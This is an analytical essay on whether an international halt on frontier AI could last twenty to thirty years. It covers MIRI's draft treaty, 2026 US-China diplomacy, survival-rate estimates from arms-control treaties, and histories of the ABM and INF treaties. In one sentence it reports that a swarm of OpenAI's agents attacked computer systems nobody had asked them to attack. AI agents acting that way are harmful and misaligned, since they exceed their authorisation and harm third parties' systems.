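# Could an International Halt on Frontier AI Last Twenty to Thirty Years?

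## What an AI halt is and why it might have to last for decades

An AI halt is an agreement among states to stop developing AI systems above a set level of capability, while people continue to use existing systems. Its advocates worry that companies may build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. They want governments to stop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) from advancing until researchers solve this problem. Some advocates think that could take twenty or thirty years. As of December 2026, no such halt exists.

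People proposed pausing AI development before anyone had a plan for doing it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months. In late 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and until the public strongly supported it. The signatories did not specify what states would have to do to bring about the prohibition.

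### What states would give up and what they would keep

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed answer in the form of a draft treaty with commentary. Four members of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published it that November. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the council would decide by unanimous consensus, so either government could block a decision. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training runs and update the technical definitions.

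The central rule is a compute cap, a limit on how much calculation anyone may use to train one AI system, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Nobody in the coalition could carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and would be monitored, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product, would have a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP.

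These limits are strict even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI cites an estimate that about thirty models, starting with GPT-4, used more than 10²⁵. Companies could keep running those models but could not train new ones of that size. The drafters chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

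To enforce the cap, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. Intelligence services and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips are easier to track because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and the advanced lithography machines TSMC needs come only from ASML in the Netherlands. Inspectors at the facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

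Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they propose it anyway because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train an AI. They use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level falls about threefold every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would then take less than 10²² in seven years, and its maker would not have to report the run. A cap on computing alone would therefore stop working long before a halt of several decades ended. So members would also ban or supervise work on more efficient training methods, on training spread over scattered machines, and on better AI chips. Checking this is harder than counting chips, and the drafters would rely on interviews, intelligence work and protected whistleblowers. They think it helps that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

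People could still legally use today's general-purpose models, and companies could keep developing narrow systems for purposes such as driving, medical diagnosis or industrial automation. A member under suspicion would have five days to answer an inquiry, and a confirmed violation could bring closer monitoring, sanctions or the loss of hardware. The parties would hold a review conference every three years and could leave under an exit article after a notice period.

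The drafters set no end date, but want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest the parties might recognise that point when alignment researchers (who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) have a years-long record of solving problems, experts agree that their methods work on superintelligence, controls against misuse are strong, and a single project under global monitoring takes over further development.

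### Five years or thirty

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, proposed a shorter pause of about five years in its 2026 "Plan A". Scher and colleagues had already considered a pause of that length. They think it might cut the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be enough.

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI systems can do the safety research themselves. If they can, a few careful years with capable but not superhuman models might produce what human researchers would need decades to find. Scher and colleagues doubt this for two reasons. First, early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and building better ones brings back the danger the halt was meant to remove. Second, the systems would have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable enough that people could get honest work from them, before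 anyone had learned how to make them so. Scher and colleagues call the plan an irresponsible gamble given the stakes, though they do not claim it must fail.

If people have to do the alignment work themselves, no one can say when it will be finished, because the field is young and experts differ widely on how hard the problem is. The drafters conclude that governments should prepare for a long halt, since they could lift it early if alignment proved easy. They add that unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power would take years to deal with even if alignment were solved quickly. This is a reasonable way to plan under uncertainty, but it assumes that governments which sign up for decades will still be complying decades later. If they will not, a five-year agreement that holds might be better than a thirty-year agreement that collapses in its third year and leaves everyone racing again.

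A second argument for a halt lasting decades is based on the time needed to raise more capable researchers. Some advocates of a long halt hope that parents will be able to use genetic techniques to have children of much higher intelligence, who would grow up to solve problems that present researchers cannot. If the technique were ready on the day the halt began, the first children would be born about a year later. Very gifted people might start original research at twenty, and those who follow the usual path through a doctorate at about twenty-six. The first of them would therefore start work between about the twenty-first and twenty-seventh years of the halt, with the research itself still to do. If the technique needed another five years of development, even thirty years seems barely long enough.

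The value of a halt that ends early depends on which of these arguments it rests on. If it broke down in its fifteenth year, the world would still have gained fifteen years of work, provided ordinary researchers had been making steady progress. But if the plan was to wait for a more capable generation, its oldest members would be only about fourteen, too young to have contributed much.

### Where politics stands in December 2026

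Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no political will for their agreement, but in 2026 the people running the leading American AI companies began asking for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave two reasons for changing his mind in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

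Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and he hoped it would gain "an extra year or two". He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he thinks today's models are strong enough. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for slower development within days, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei thought the most feasible agreement between governments would be a ban on narrow, plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. He thought joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which he compared to the Cold War caps on missile numbers, would be hardest.

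Amodei's point about AI building AI also matters for the MIRI draft, in which Scher and colleagues designed a regime that controls training and leaves the use of existing models mostly alone. They warned that this would stop working once a trained model could substantially automate AI development, since governments would then have to control how people use the model as well. If Amodei is right about the summer of 2026, a halt that began in 2027 would probably have to restrict how companies use the systems they already own, which governments would find harder to win support for.

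The first official reactions were negative. On 14 September President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and the same day China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that both leaders had rejected a slowdown, though her evidence for Xi Jinping's position is his ministry's statement and the views of outside analysts. One of them, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, said Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reshape the balance of power. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, saw Amodei's letter as an attempt to keep a shrinking lead. The MIRI drafters list the loss of the American lead among the costs of their agreement. Each side can therefore see a halt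 as a concession to the other.

Ten days later the two leaders met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", the American text uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general. The Chinese text keeps "AI" in otherwise almost identical sentences, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident, and quoted its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the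 new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

November followed the same pattern. On the 10th, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On the 16th, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. On the 19th, Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't mention limiting development. The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military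 action. He said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The MIRI team imagined reaching its treaty gradually, and its sequence of steps gives a rough measure of how far this diplomacy has come. In the first step, the two governments promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. In the second, they open secure channels between senior officials, disclose what their most powerful systems can do, and notify each other of major training runs. They negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel belongs to the second step, but Washington and Beijing have not announced any exchange of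 notices about training runs.

AI companies have started to argue about what a limit would measure. On 30 November, The Next Web reported, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A halt between rival states would need a measurable limit that neither side could fake, and these two American companies, which both want to slow down, do not yet agree on one.

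### How a halt can end

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump's term ends in January 2029. A halt that began in 2027 and lasted twenty to thirty years would end between 2047 and 2057, spanning five to eight US presidential terms. Any later president could decide that a predecessor had made a bad deal.

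Political durability is the length of time for which states keep a restraint in force and obey it. It is separate from technical enforceability, which concerns whether inspectors could catch a cheat. A halt could be easy to verify and still fail because a government openly walked away. It also helps to separate a treaty's legal life, the years it is formally in force, from its effective life, the years in which its main parties in fact obey its main limits. The two can come apart by a decade or more, depending on how the agreement ends:

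- Withdrawal: a party announces that it is leaving, usually after a notice period.
- Expiry: the agreement reaches its end date and the parties fail to renew it. The MIRI draft avoids this by tying its end to conditions.
- Suspension: a party declares that it will stop applying the agreement but does not formally leave.
- Secret breach: a party stays in and builds the forbidden systems anyway. The others may go on obeying for years. Scher and colleagues name covert state projects as one of the main threats to their agreement, and they point out that mere fear of such a project could lead a government to abandon the halt and build superintelligence itself.
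- Hollowing out: the text stays in force while officials raise the thresholds, exempt the armed forces, or accept ever more general systems as "narrow" ones. Under the MIRI draft the Technical Body may revise most definitions unless the Executive Council vetoes the change, so Washington and Beijing could loosen the halt a long way without either of them breaking a rule.

A halt can also end in success, if the parties agree that researchers have solved the safety problem and lift the limits. That would not be a failure of durability, but outsiders might find it hard to tell the difference. Whether experts agree that alignment is solved is a matter of judgment, and a government tired of the halt will be inclined to decide that they do.

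## Working out a base rate from the lifespans of past treaties

To forecast how long a halt might last, we can start with how long governments have kept other promises not to build things. The share of those promises that lasted twenty or thirty years is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among comparable past cases. Much of the answer depends on which set of cases, or reference class, forecasters choose.

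### Which treaties are comparable

The closest match to a halt is an agreement by two or a few great powers to limit their own major weapons. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed treaties that might serve as models for an AI agreement. Finke considered the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) perhaps the nearest, because two rivals accepted detailed technical limits and let each other check them. Finke also found similarities in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, under which both sides gave up a possible military advantage by limiting future technology, and in the Washington Naval Treaty, which set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built. The drawback is that there are only about a dozen such agreements.

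A halt also resembles the broad bans, such as those on biological and chemical weapons, because nearly every state would eventually have to join and renounce a capability entirely. But most members of a broad ban never wanted the weapon, and the ban survives if one of them leaves, whereas a halt would not survive if the United States or China left.

The largest class, all treaties, has thousands of cases, most about matters like labour standards or air travel. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *IL/IR Symposium* (2013), an online debate among international lawyers, complained that treaty databases are often too narrow or too broad, for instance because they mix bilateral with multilateral agreements. For a halt that depends on Washington and Beijing, the great-power limits are the best starting point, and the other two classes show how much the base rate depends on which class is chosen.

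### Thirteen treaties and their dates

Seven of the thirteen treaties below are agreements between great powers. Five of these capped battleships and other warships (Washington), missile defences (ABM), long-range nuclear arms (START I and New START), and tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe (CFE). The other two banned medium-range land-based missiles (INF) and let rivals photograph each other's territory from the air (Open Skies). The remaining six treaties are broad bans that keep weapons out of Antarctica and weapons of mass destruction out of orbit, stop the spread of nuclear weapons (the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT), and outlaw biological weapons, chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, a catalogue for the US Congress, gives the year of entry into force and the 2025 status of most of these treaties.

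| Treaty | Signed | In force | First serious breach or suspension | Legal end | Legal life, years | Effective life, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval | Feb 1922 | Aug 1923 | Late 1920s, overweight cruisers | Dec 1936 | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| ABM | May 1972 | Oct 1972 | 1983, Soviet radar | Jun 2002 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| INF | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 | 2014, US finding against Russia | Aug 2019 | 31.2 | 26.2 |
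| CFE | Nov 1990 | Nov 1992 | Dec 2007, Russia suspends | Nov 2023, Russia leaves | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| START I | Jul 1991 | Dec 1994 | None of a main limit | Dec 2009 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Open Skies | Mar 1992 | Jan 2002 | 2014, Russia restricts flights | Nov 2020, US leaves | 18.9 | about 12 |
| New START | Apr 2010 | Feb 2011 | Feb 2023, Russia suspends participation | Feb 2026 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Antarctic | Dec 1959 | Jun 1961 | None | In force | 65.4 so far | 65.4 so far |
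| Outer Space | Jan 1967 | Oct 1967 | None established | In force | 59.2 so far | 59.2 so far |
| NPT | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | 1991, Iraq's secret programme exposed | In force | 56.7 so far | 56.7 so far |
| Biological Weapons | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | 1975, secret Soviet programme | In force | 51.7 so far | 0 |
| Chemical Weapons | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 2014, Syria; 2018, Russia | In force | 29.6 so far | 20.9 |
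| Mine Ban | Dec 1997 | Mar 1999 | 2025, Ukraine suspends | In force | 27.8 so far | 26.4 |

Each lifespan starts at entry into force. The legal lifespan ends when the treaty expires or one of the main rivals leaves, even if smaller members stay. CFE and Open Skies still exist on paper among the remaining members, but they no longer bind the rivals whose forces they were meant to regulate. Finke's appendix is a good guide to exit clauses, but it wrongly has Japan giving notice to end the Washington treaty after twenty-four years. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later.

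Deciding when a treaty's effective life ended takes more judgment. It ends when a main party breaks or suspends a main limit and does not put it right. In 1983 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviets admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The limits on missile defences held, so the treaty's effective life runs to 2002. Russia refused to let New START inspections resume after a pause during the pandemic, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. But it promised to keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, and a senior American official told an interviewer that US intelligence had confirmed it was still within them at the end of that year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), Russian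 officials said six days after the treaty expired that they would keep to its limits as long as the United States did, which means a treaty's effective life can outlast its legal one.

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force for over fifty years, but its effective life is zero. The Soviet Union, which helped to write it, ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it from the start, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention's effective life ends in 2018, when Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury. Russia denies responsibility.

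The NPT's effective lifespan has not ended, because the states that broke the treaty, such as Iraq and North Korea, were not great powers. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though many members do not accept that it validly left. Iran may be the next to withdraw. In November 2026 a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand" (Press TV, *NPT withdrawal a serious national demand in Iran*, 2026). Eight days later the head of the parliament's national security committee said members would quickly pass the necessary law once the leadership decided (Parlamentskaya Gazeta, *Fars*, 2026).

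The Mine Ban Treaty counts as effective only until 2025, when Ukraine suspended its participation and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave. Over 150 members remain, but these six had the most reason to want mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

### Counting treaties that are still alive

Six of the thirteen treaties have not ended, and two of those are less than thirty years old. One of the two, the Chemical Weapons Convention, will turn thirty in April 2027, but nobody knows whether it will last until then. Counting it as a failure would be wrong because it has not ended, and leaving it out would ignore the more than twenty-nine years it has already lasted.

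Statisticians face the same problem in medical trials, where some patients are still alive when the study closes. They use survival analysis, which counts these patients for as long as they were observed and then treats them as "censored" rather than as deaths. Political scientists and lawyers also use the method. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* applied it to American treaties and executive agreements, which presidents conclude without the Senate's consent, and found that the treaties last longer.

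The method treats the thirteen treaties as if they had all entered into force on the same day and tracks how long each remains legally in force. The Washington treaty ends after 13.4 years, leaving twelve. START I and New START both end at fifteen years and Open Skies at 18.9, leaving nine. So 9/13, or 69 percent, survive twenty years. The Mine Ban and the Chemical Weapons Convention are still in force, but they leave the count at 27.8 and 29.6 years, their current ages. That leaves seven treaties, and six remain after the ABM Treaty ends at 29.7 years. Multiplying 9/13 by 6/7 gives a thirty-year survival rate of 59 percent. Counting the two younger treaties as ended would have given 46 percent, and excluding them altogether 55 percent.

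The same procedure gives these rates for each class:

| Class | Legal life, 20 years | Legal life, 30 years | Effective life, 20 years | Effective life, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power limits (7) | 43% | 29% | 29% | 0% |
| Broad bans (6) | 100% | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| All thirteen | 69% | 59% | 54% | 23% |
| All multilateral treaties (5,416), no member leaving | about 95% | about 92% | no data | no data |

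The last row is a rough estimate from the general withdrawal statistics described below. Thirty years looks nearly certain if a halt is like a broad ban and we count only how long the treaty stays legally in force. But if a halt is like a great-power limit and we count how long the parties complied, no case lasted that long. The ABM Treaty came closest, falling about four months short.

### From lifespans to a yearly risk

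With so few cases, the shares jump whenever one treaty crosses a line. A steadier summary is the hazard rate, the chance that an agreement still alive at the start of a year ends during that year. If the hazard h is the same every year, the chance of surviving T years is

S(T) = (1 − h)^T

A treaty with a hazard of 4 percent has a 96 percent chance of getting through its first year, 0.96 × 0.96 = 92 percent of getting through two, and so on. Small yearly risks add up over a generation:

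| Yearly hazard | Alive after 20 years | Alive after 25 years | Alive after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 60% | 55% |
| 4% | 44% | 36% | 29% |
| 6% | 29% | 21% | 16% |

An even chance of lasting twenty-five years requires a yearly hazard of 2.7 percent, and a 90 percent chance requires about 0.4 percent.

The estimated annual hazard is the number of endings divided by the total years the treaties lasted. The seven great-power treaties lasted a total of 154 years and all ended, which gives 7/154, or about 4.5 percent a year. Using their effective lives instead gives about 5.5 percent. A stricter rule would count a treaty as ended at any serious breach or suspension, including the Krasnoyarsk radar, Russia's suspension of New START, and the missile tests that Russia reportedly began in 2008 and that led to the American finding that it had violated the INF Treaty. That raises the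 figure to about 7 percent. These three hazards imply roughly a 32, 24 and 16 percent chance, respectively, of a treaty lasting twenty-five years.

The broad bans have been in force for a combined 290 years and none has legally ended, but their yearly risk of ending may still be above zero. When an event hasn't happened in N years of observation, a common rule of thumb puts its highest plausible yearly rate at about 3/N, which here is about 1 percent. Even at that rate, 78 percent of such treaties would still be in force after twenty-five years.

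### How often states leave treaties in general

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, tested international lawyers' long-held assumption that states almost never leave treaties, using a database of withdrawals from multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations. He counted 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004. From 1975 on, states left multilateral treaties about once every ten days. But the withdrawals were concentrated in a few agreements, and only 191 (3.5 percent) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had lost any members.

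Older treaties were more likely to have lost a member. Of those concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14 percent had lost at least one by the end of 2004. If those first departures were spread evenly over the intervening years, about 95 percent of treaties would last twenty years without anyone leaving, and about 92 percent would last thirty.

Helfer's figures also allow a rough estimate of the risk that a single member leaves. In ten of the twelve five-year periods he studied, withdrawals were 0.5 to 1.3 percent of all ratifications up to that point, or 0.1 to 0.3 percent a year. If two essential parties to a great-power limit share its yearly hazard of 4.5 percent equally, each has a more than 2 percent chance of ending the treaty in a given year, roughly ten times the general rate or more.

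Part of the gap comes from what Helfer counted. Some withdrawals are administrative, as when a foreign ministry drops an obsolete labour convention or replaces it with a revised one. He also left out bilateral treaties, partly because one party's departure ends them and partly because the records are less complete. He noted that withdrawals from bilateral treaties are much more common, and a halt that depends on two governments is closer to those treaties than to the ones he counted.

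Later researchers have found even lower rates. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010 and only 572 withdrawals. His count excludes joint terminations, covering only cases where one state left while the others remained bound. In 222 of the 572 cases the state was the first to leave its treaty, and he analysed those separately because one departure makes others more likely. For a halt, that risk of further departures matters more than the low total.

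International organisations show a similar pattern. According to Good Authority's *good to know exiting an international organization*, states withdrew from them 387 times between 1914 and 2022. Withdrawals affected 17 percent of organisations and occurred in 2 percent of country-years, so a typical state leaves one about once every fifty years. The rate has not risen over the last ten to fifteen years, though a United Nations University policy brief (2026) notes that Brexit and the American departure from the World Health Organization make withdrawal seem increasingly common.

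In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubt that one member's departure generally ends an organisation. That supports counting the NPT as still in force after North Korea's exit, but it is weak evidence that a halt would survive a withdrawal, because two members would matter far more than the rest. One of them, the United States, has withdrawn support from an international agreement or organisation more than 160 times since 1945, about twice a year, according to the *ExitUS Dataset*.

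### Testing the method

Seven cases are too few to estimate a hazard rate precisely. The usual 95 percent interval around the legal figure runs from about 1.8 to 9.4 percent a year, which implies a chance of lasting twenty-five years between 63 and 9 percent. Small choices about counting also change the result substantially. Counting from signature instead of entry into force raises the share of great-power limits that lasted twenty years from 43 to 57 percent, and the share that lasted thirty years from 29 to 43 percent.

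Treating successor treaties as one regime changes the base rate even more. The United States and Russia replaced START I with New START after a gap of fourteen months, so the two treaties together spanned thirty-one years. Counting them as one agreement leaves six cases, of which four lasted more than twenty years and three more than thirty. This count is fair if the question is whether rivals can keep renewing limits. A gap would do more damage to a halt, because a government that resumed training for those fourteen months could build a much more capable system, which a later treaty could not undo.

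Adding five agreements missing from the list lowers the base rate. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, which froze American and Soviet long-range missiles, ran for five years, and the 2002 Moscow Treaty lasted less than eight before New START replaced it. The London naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 and the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 each lasted six years or less. With these five included, three of twelve great-power limits reached twenty years and two reached thirty.

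Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, offers a useful check because he assembled his cases for a different purpose. He listed 29 agreements on non-nuclear forces between adversaries in Europe since 1919 and marked ten as still in force. Most of the ten cover a single place, such as the demilitarised Åland Islands, the rules for warships in the Turkish Straits and the Belfast Agreement. None of the listed agreements that capped the arsenals of several great powers is still working.

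The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, which does not fit the record. Before 2002 the six post-war great-power treaties had been in force for a combined 59 years, and none had ended. From 2002 on they were in force for another 82 years, and all six ended, a hazard of about 7 percent a year. Picking the dividing year after seeing the data exaggerates the contrast, but the cluster is real and suggests common causes, several of which the next section discusses. Because all six treaties ended in one period of worsening relations, they are closer to two or three independent pieces of evidence than to six. A halt signed during a long period of improving relations might do as well as the treaties did before 2002, while one that met a period like the last twenty-five years would have about a 15 percent chance of surviving it.

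Governments also tend to sign the treaties they expect to be easy to keep. Cold War agreements rarely forced either superpower to change its planned nuclear forces much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), an earlier edition of the catalogue. If even those limits ended at a rate of 4 or 5 percent a year, a halt that made both sides abandon their main technological programme should be less likely to last, unless fear of AI gave them a far stronger reason to keep it.

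Long life may also be a sign that a treaty requires little of its members. Budlong (2021), in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, found that arms control agreements lasted longest when at least one member had nuclear weapons, and that having no verification regime also helped them last. She measured only how long treaties stayed in force, not whether members complied. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, stayed in force for years while one member built the banned weapons on a large scale.

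No government in the table has given up a profitable technology with uses throughout the economy. Nobody was earning much from missile defences or nerve gas, and the Antarctic Treaty closed down no businesses. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the nearest precedent for giving up a commercial product. Finke notes that none of its 197 members has ever left. But those chemicals had a limited range of uses, and manufacturers could develop substitutes. The Paris climate agreement affects far more of the economy, and the United States has twice given notice to leave it, even though each government sets its own target.

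## Why the ABM, INF and New START treaties ended and two older bans endured

All six post-war great-power treaties ended between 2002 and 2026, and a yearly hazard rate cannot explain why they ended so close together. The decisions that ended three of them, the ABM, INF and New START treaties, are well known. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force over the same years, although members had violated both. Tracing the decisions in each case makes it easier to tell which causes of failure were specific to missiles or to the presidents of the day, and which would also threaten a halt on AI.

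### The ABM Treaty, 1972 to 2002

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. Each superpower deterred the other by being able to strike back after an attack. If one of them could shoot down most of the missiles that survived its first strike, it might be tempted to attack, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. So the treaty allowed each country only two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Neither country could defend its whole territory, or develop interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of a country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could also guide interceptors.

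The ABM Treaty did not require either side to give up much that it wanted in the 1970s. The United States finished its one missile-defense site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and closed it within months because Congress thought it wasn't worth the money. The Soviet Union kept a small system around Moscow.

In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. Former Soviet officials later explained that the government had chosen the site because a radar on the frozen northern coast would have cost far more. In 1988 the Reagan administration, which had itself tried to read the ABM Treaty more loosely in 1985, said it would conclude no new agreement on strategic arms until the Soviets corrected the violation. Mikhail Gorbachev wanted such an agreement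 and had not ordered the radar, and the building was too big to hide, but the dispute still took six years to settle.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and American worries moved to smaller states. Iraq had fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during that year's Gulf War. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld concluded that North Korea or Iran could have a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to build one. Six weeks later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. In 1999 Congress passed, and Bill Clinton signed, a law making it American policy to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. Even a thin defence of the whole country would have broken the ABM treaty, so Clinton asked Russia to amend it. Russia refused, and in September 2000, after two failed tests, Clinton left the decision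 on deployment to his successor.

George W. Bush had campaigned on building the missile defence system, and he made Rumsfeld his defence secretary. His administration spent much of 2001 trying to persuade Vladimir Putin to drop the ABM Treaty jointly. On 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, it gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The notice cited states and terrorist groups seeking weapons of mass destruction, and states developing long-range missiles to deliver them. Finke records that Bush, in a separate public statement, said the treaty hindered the government in protecting Americans from attacks by such states and groups, and that the situation had changed since the Soviet collapse.

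The United States left the ABM Treaty because of countries that had never signed it. Russia was complying, and Washington did not accuse it of violations. Governments choose reasons that sound good, but Washington's stated reasons fit the sequence of events.

The United States faced few immediate consequences for leaving the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union had said that an American exit would be grounds for leaving START I, but Russia stayed in and negotiated the Moscow Treaty, according to *New START at a Glance*, a fact sheet from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that promotes arms control. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but no threat to Russian security. Russia did abandon START II, a follow-on treaty that had never entered into force. A larger consequence came in 2018, nine years after Bush left office, when Putin unveiled a nuclear-powered cruise missile, an underwater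 drone and other new weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that he has described them as a response to American missile defences.

### The INF Treaty, 1988 to 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Each sent inspectors to the other's bases and factories, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, thirteen years after the treaty entered into force. After that, each side depended on its own intelligence.

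Russian officers had disliked the INF Treaty from the start. The Deep Cuts Commission's *INF Treaty Compliance*, by a group of American, Russian and German experts, explains that critics in Moscow thought the burden was heavier for Russia because, unlike the United States, it has neighbours with missiles of the banned ranges. The military also resented that Gorbachev had agreed to scrap the Oka, a missile whose range was below the treaty's lower limit. In 2007 Russia threatened to leave because of American plans for missile defences in Europe, according to a timeline by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2019). Those plans were possible only because the ABM Treaty had ended. That October the two governments invited the rest of the world to join the INF ban, but no other country did.

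Russia stayed in the INF Treaty while developing a missile the treaty banned, the 9M729. The Obama administration began complaining privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia denied the accusation and, days later, charged that American launchers for missile interceptors in Europe could also fire banned cruise missiles. In 2016 the United States took the matter to the treaty's disputes body, the Special Verification Commission, without success. Washington did not release the missile's Russian name until late 2017, after Russia had deployed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

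The delay came partly from the need to protect intelligence sources and partly from how Russia had tested the missile. In late 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, said Russia had fired it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then fired the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

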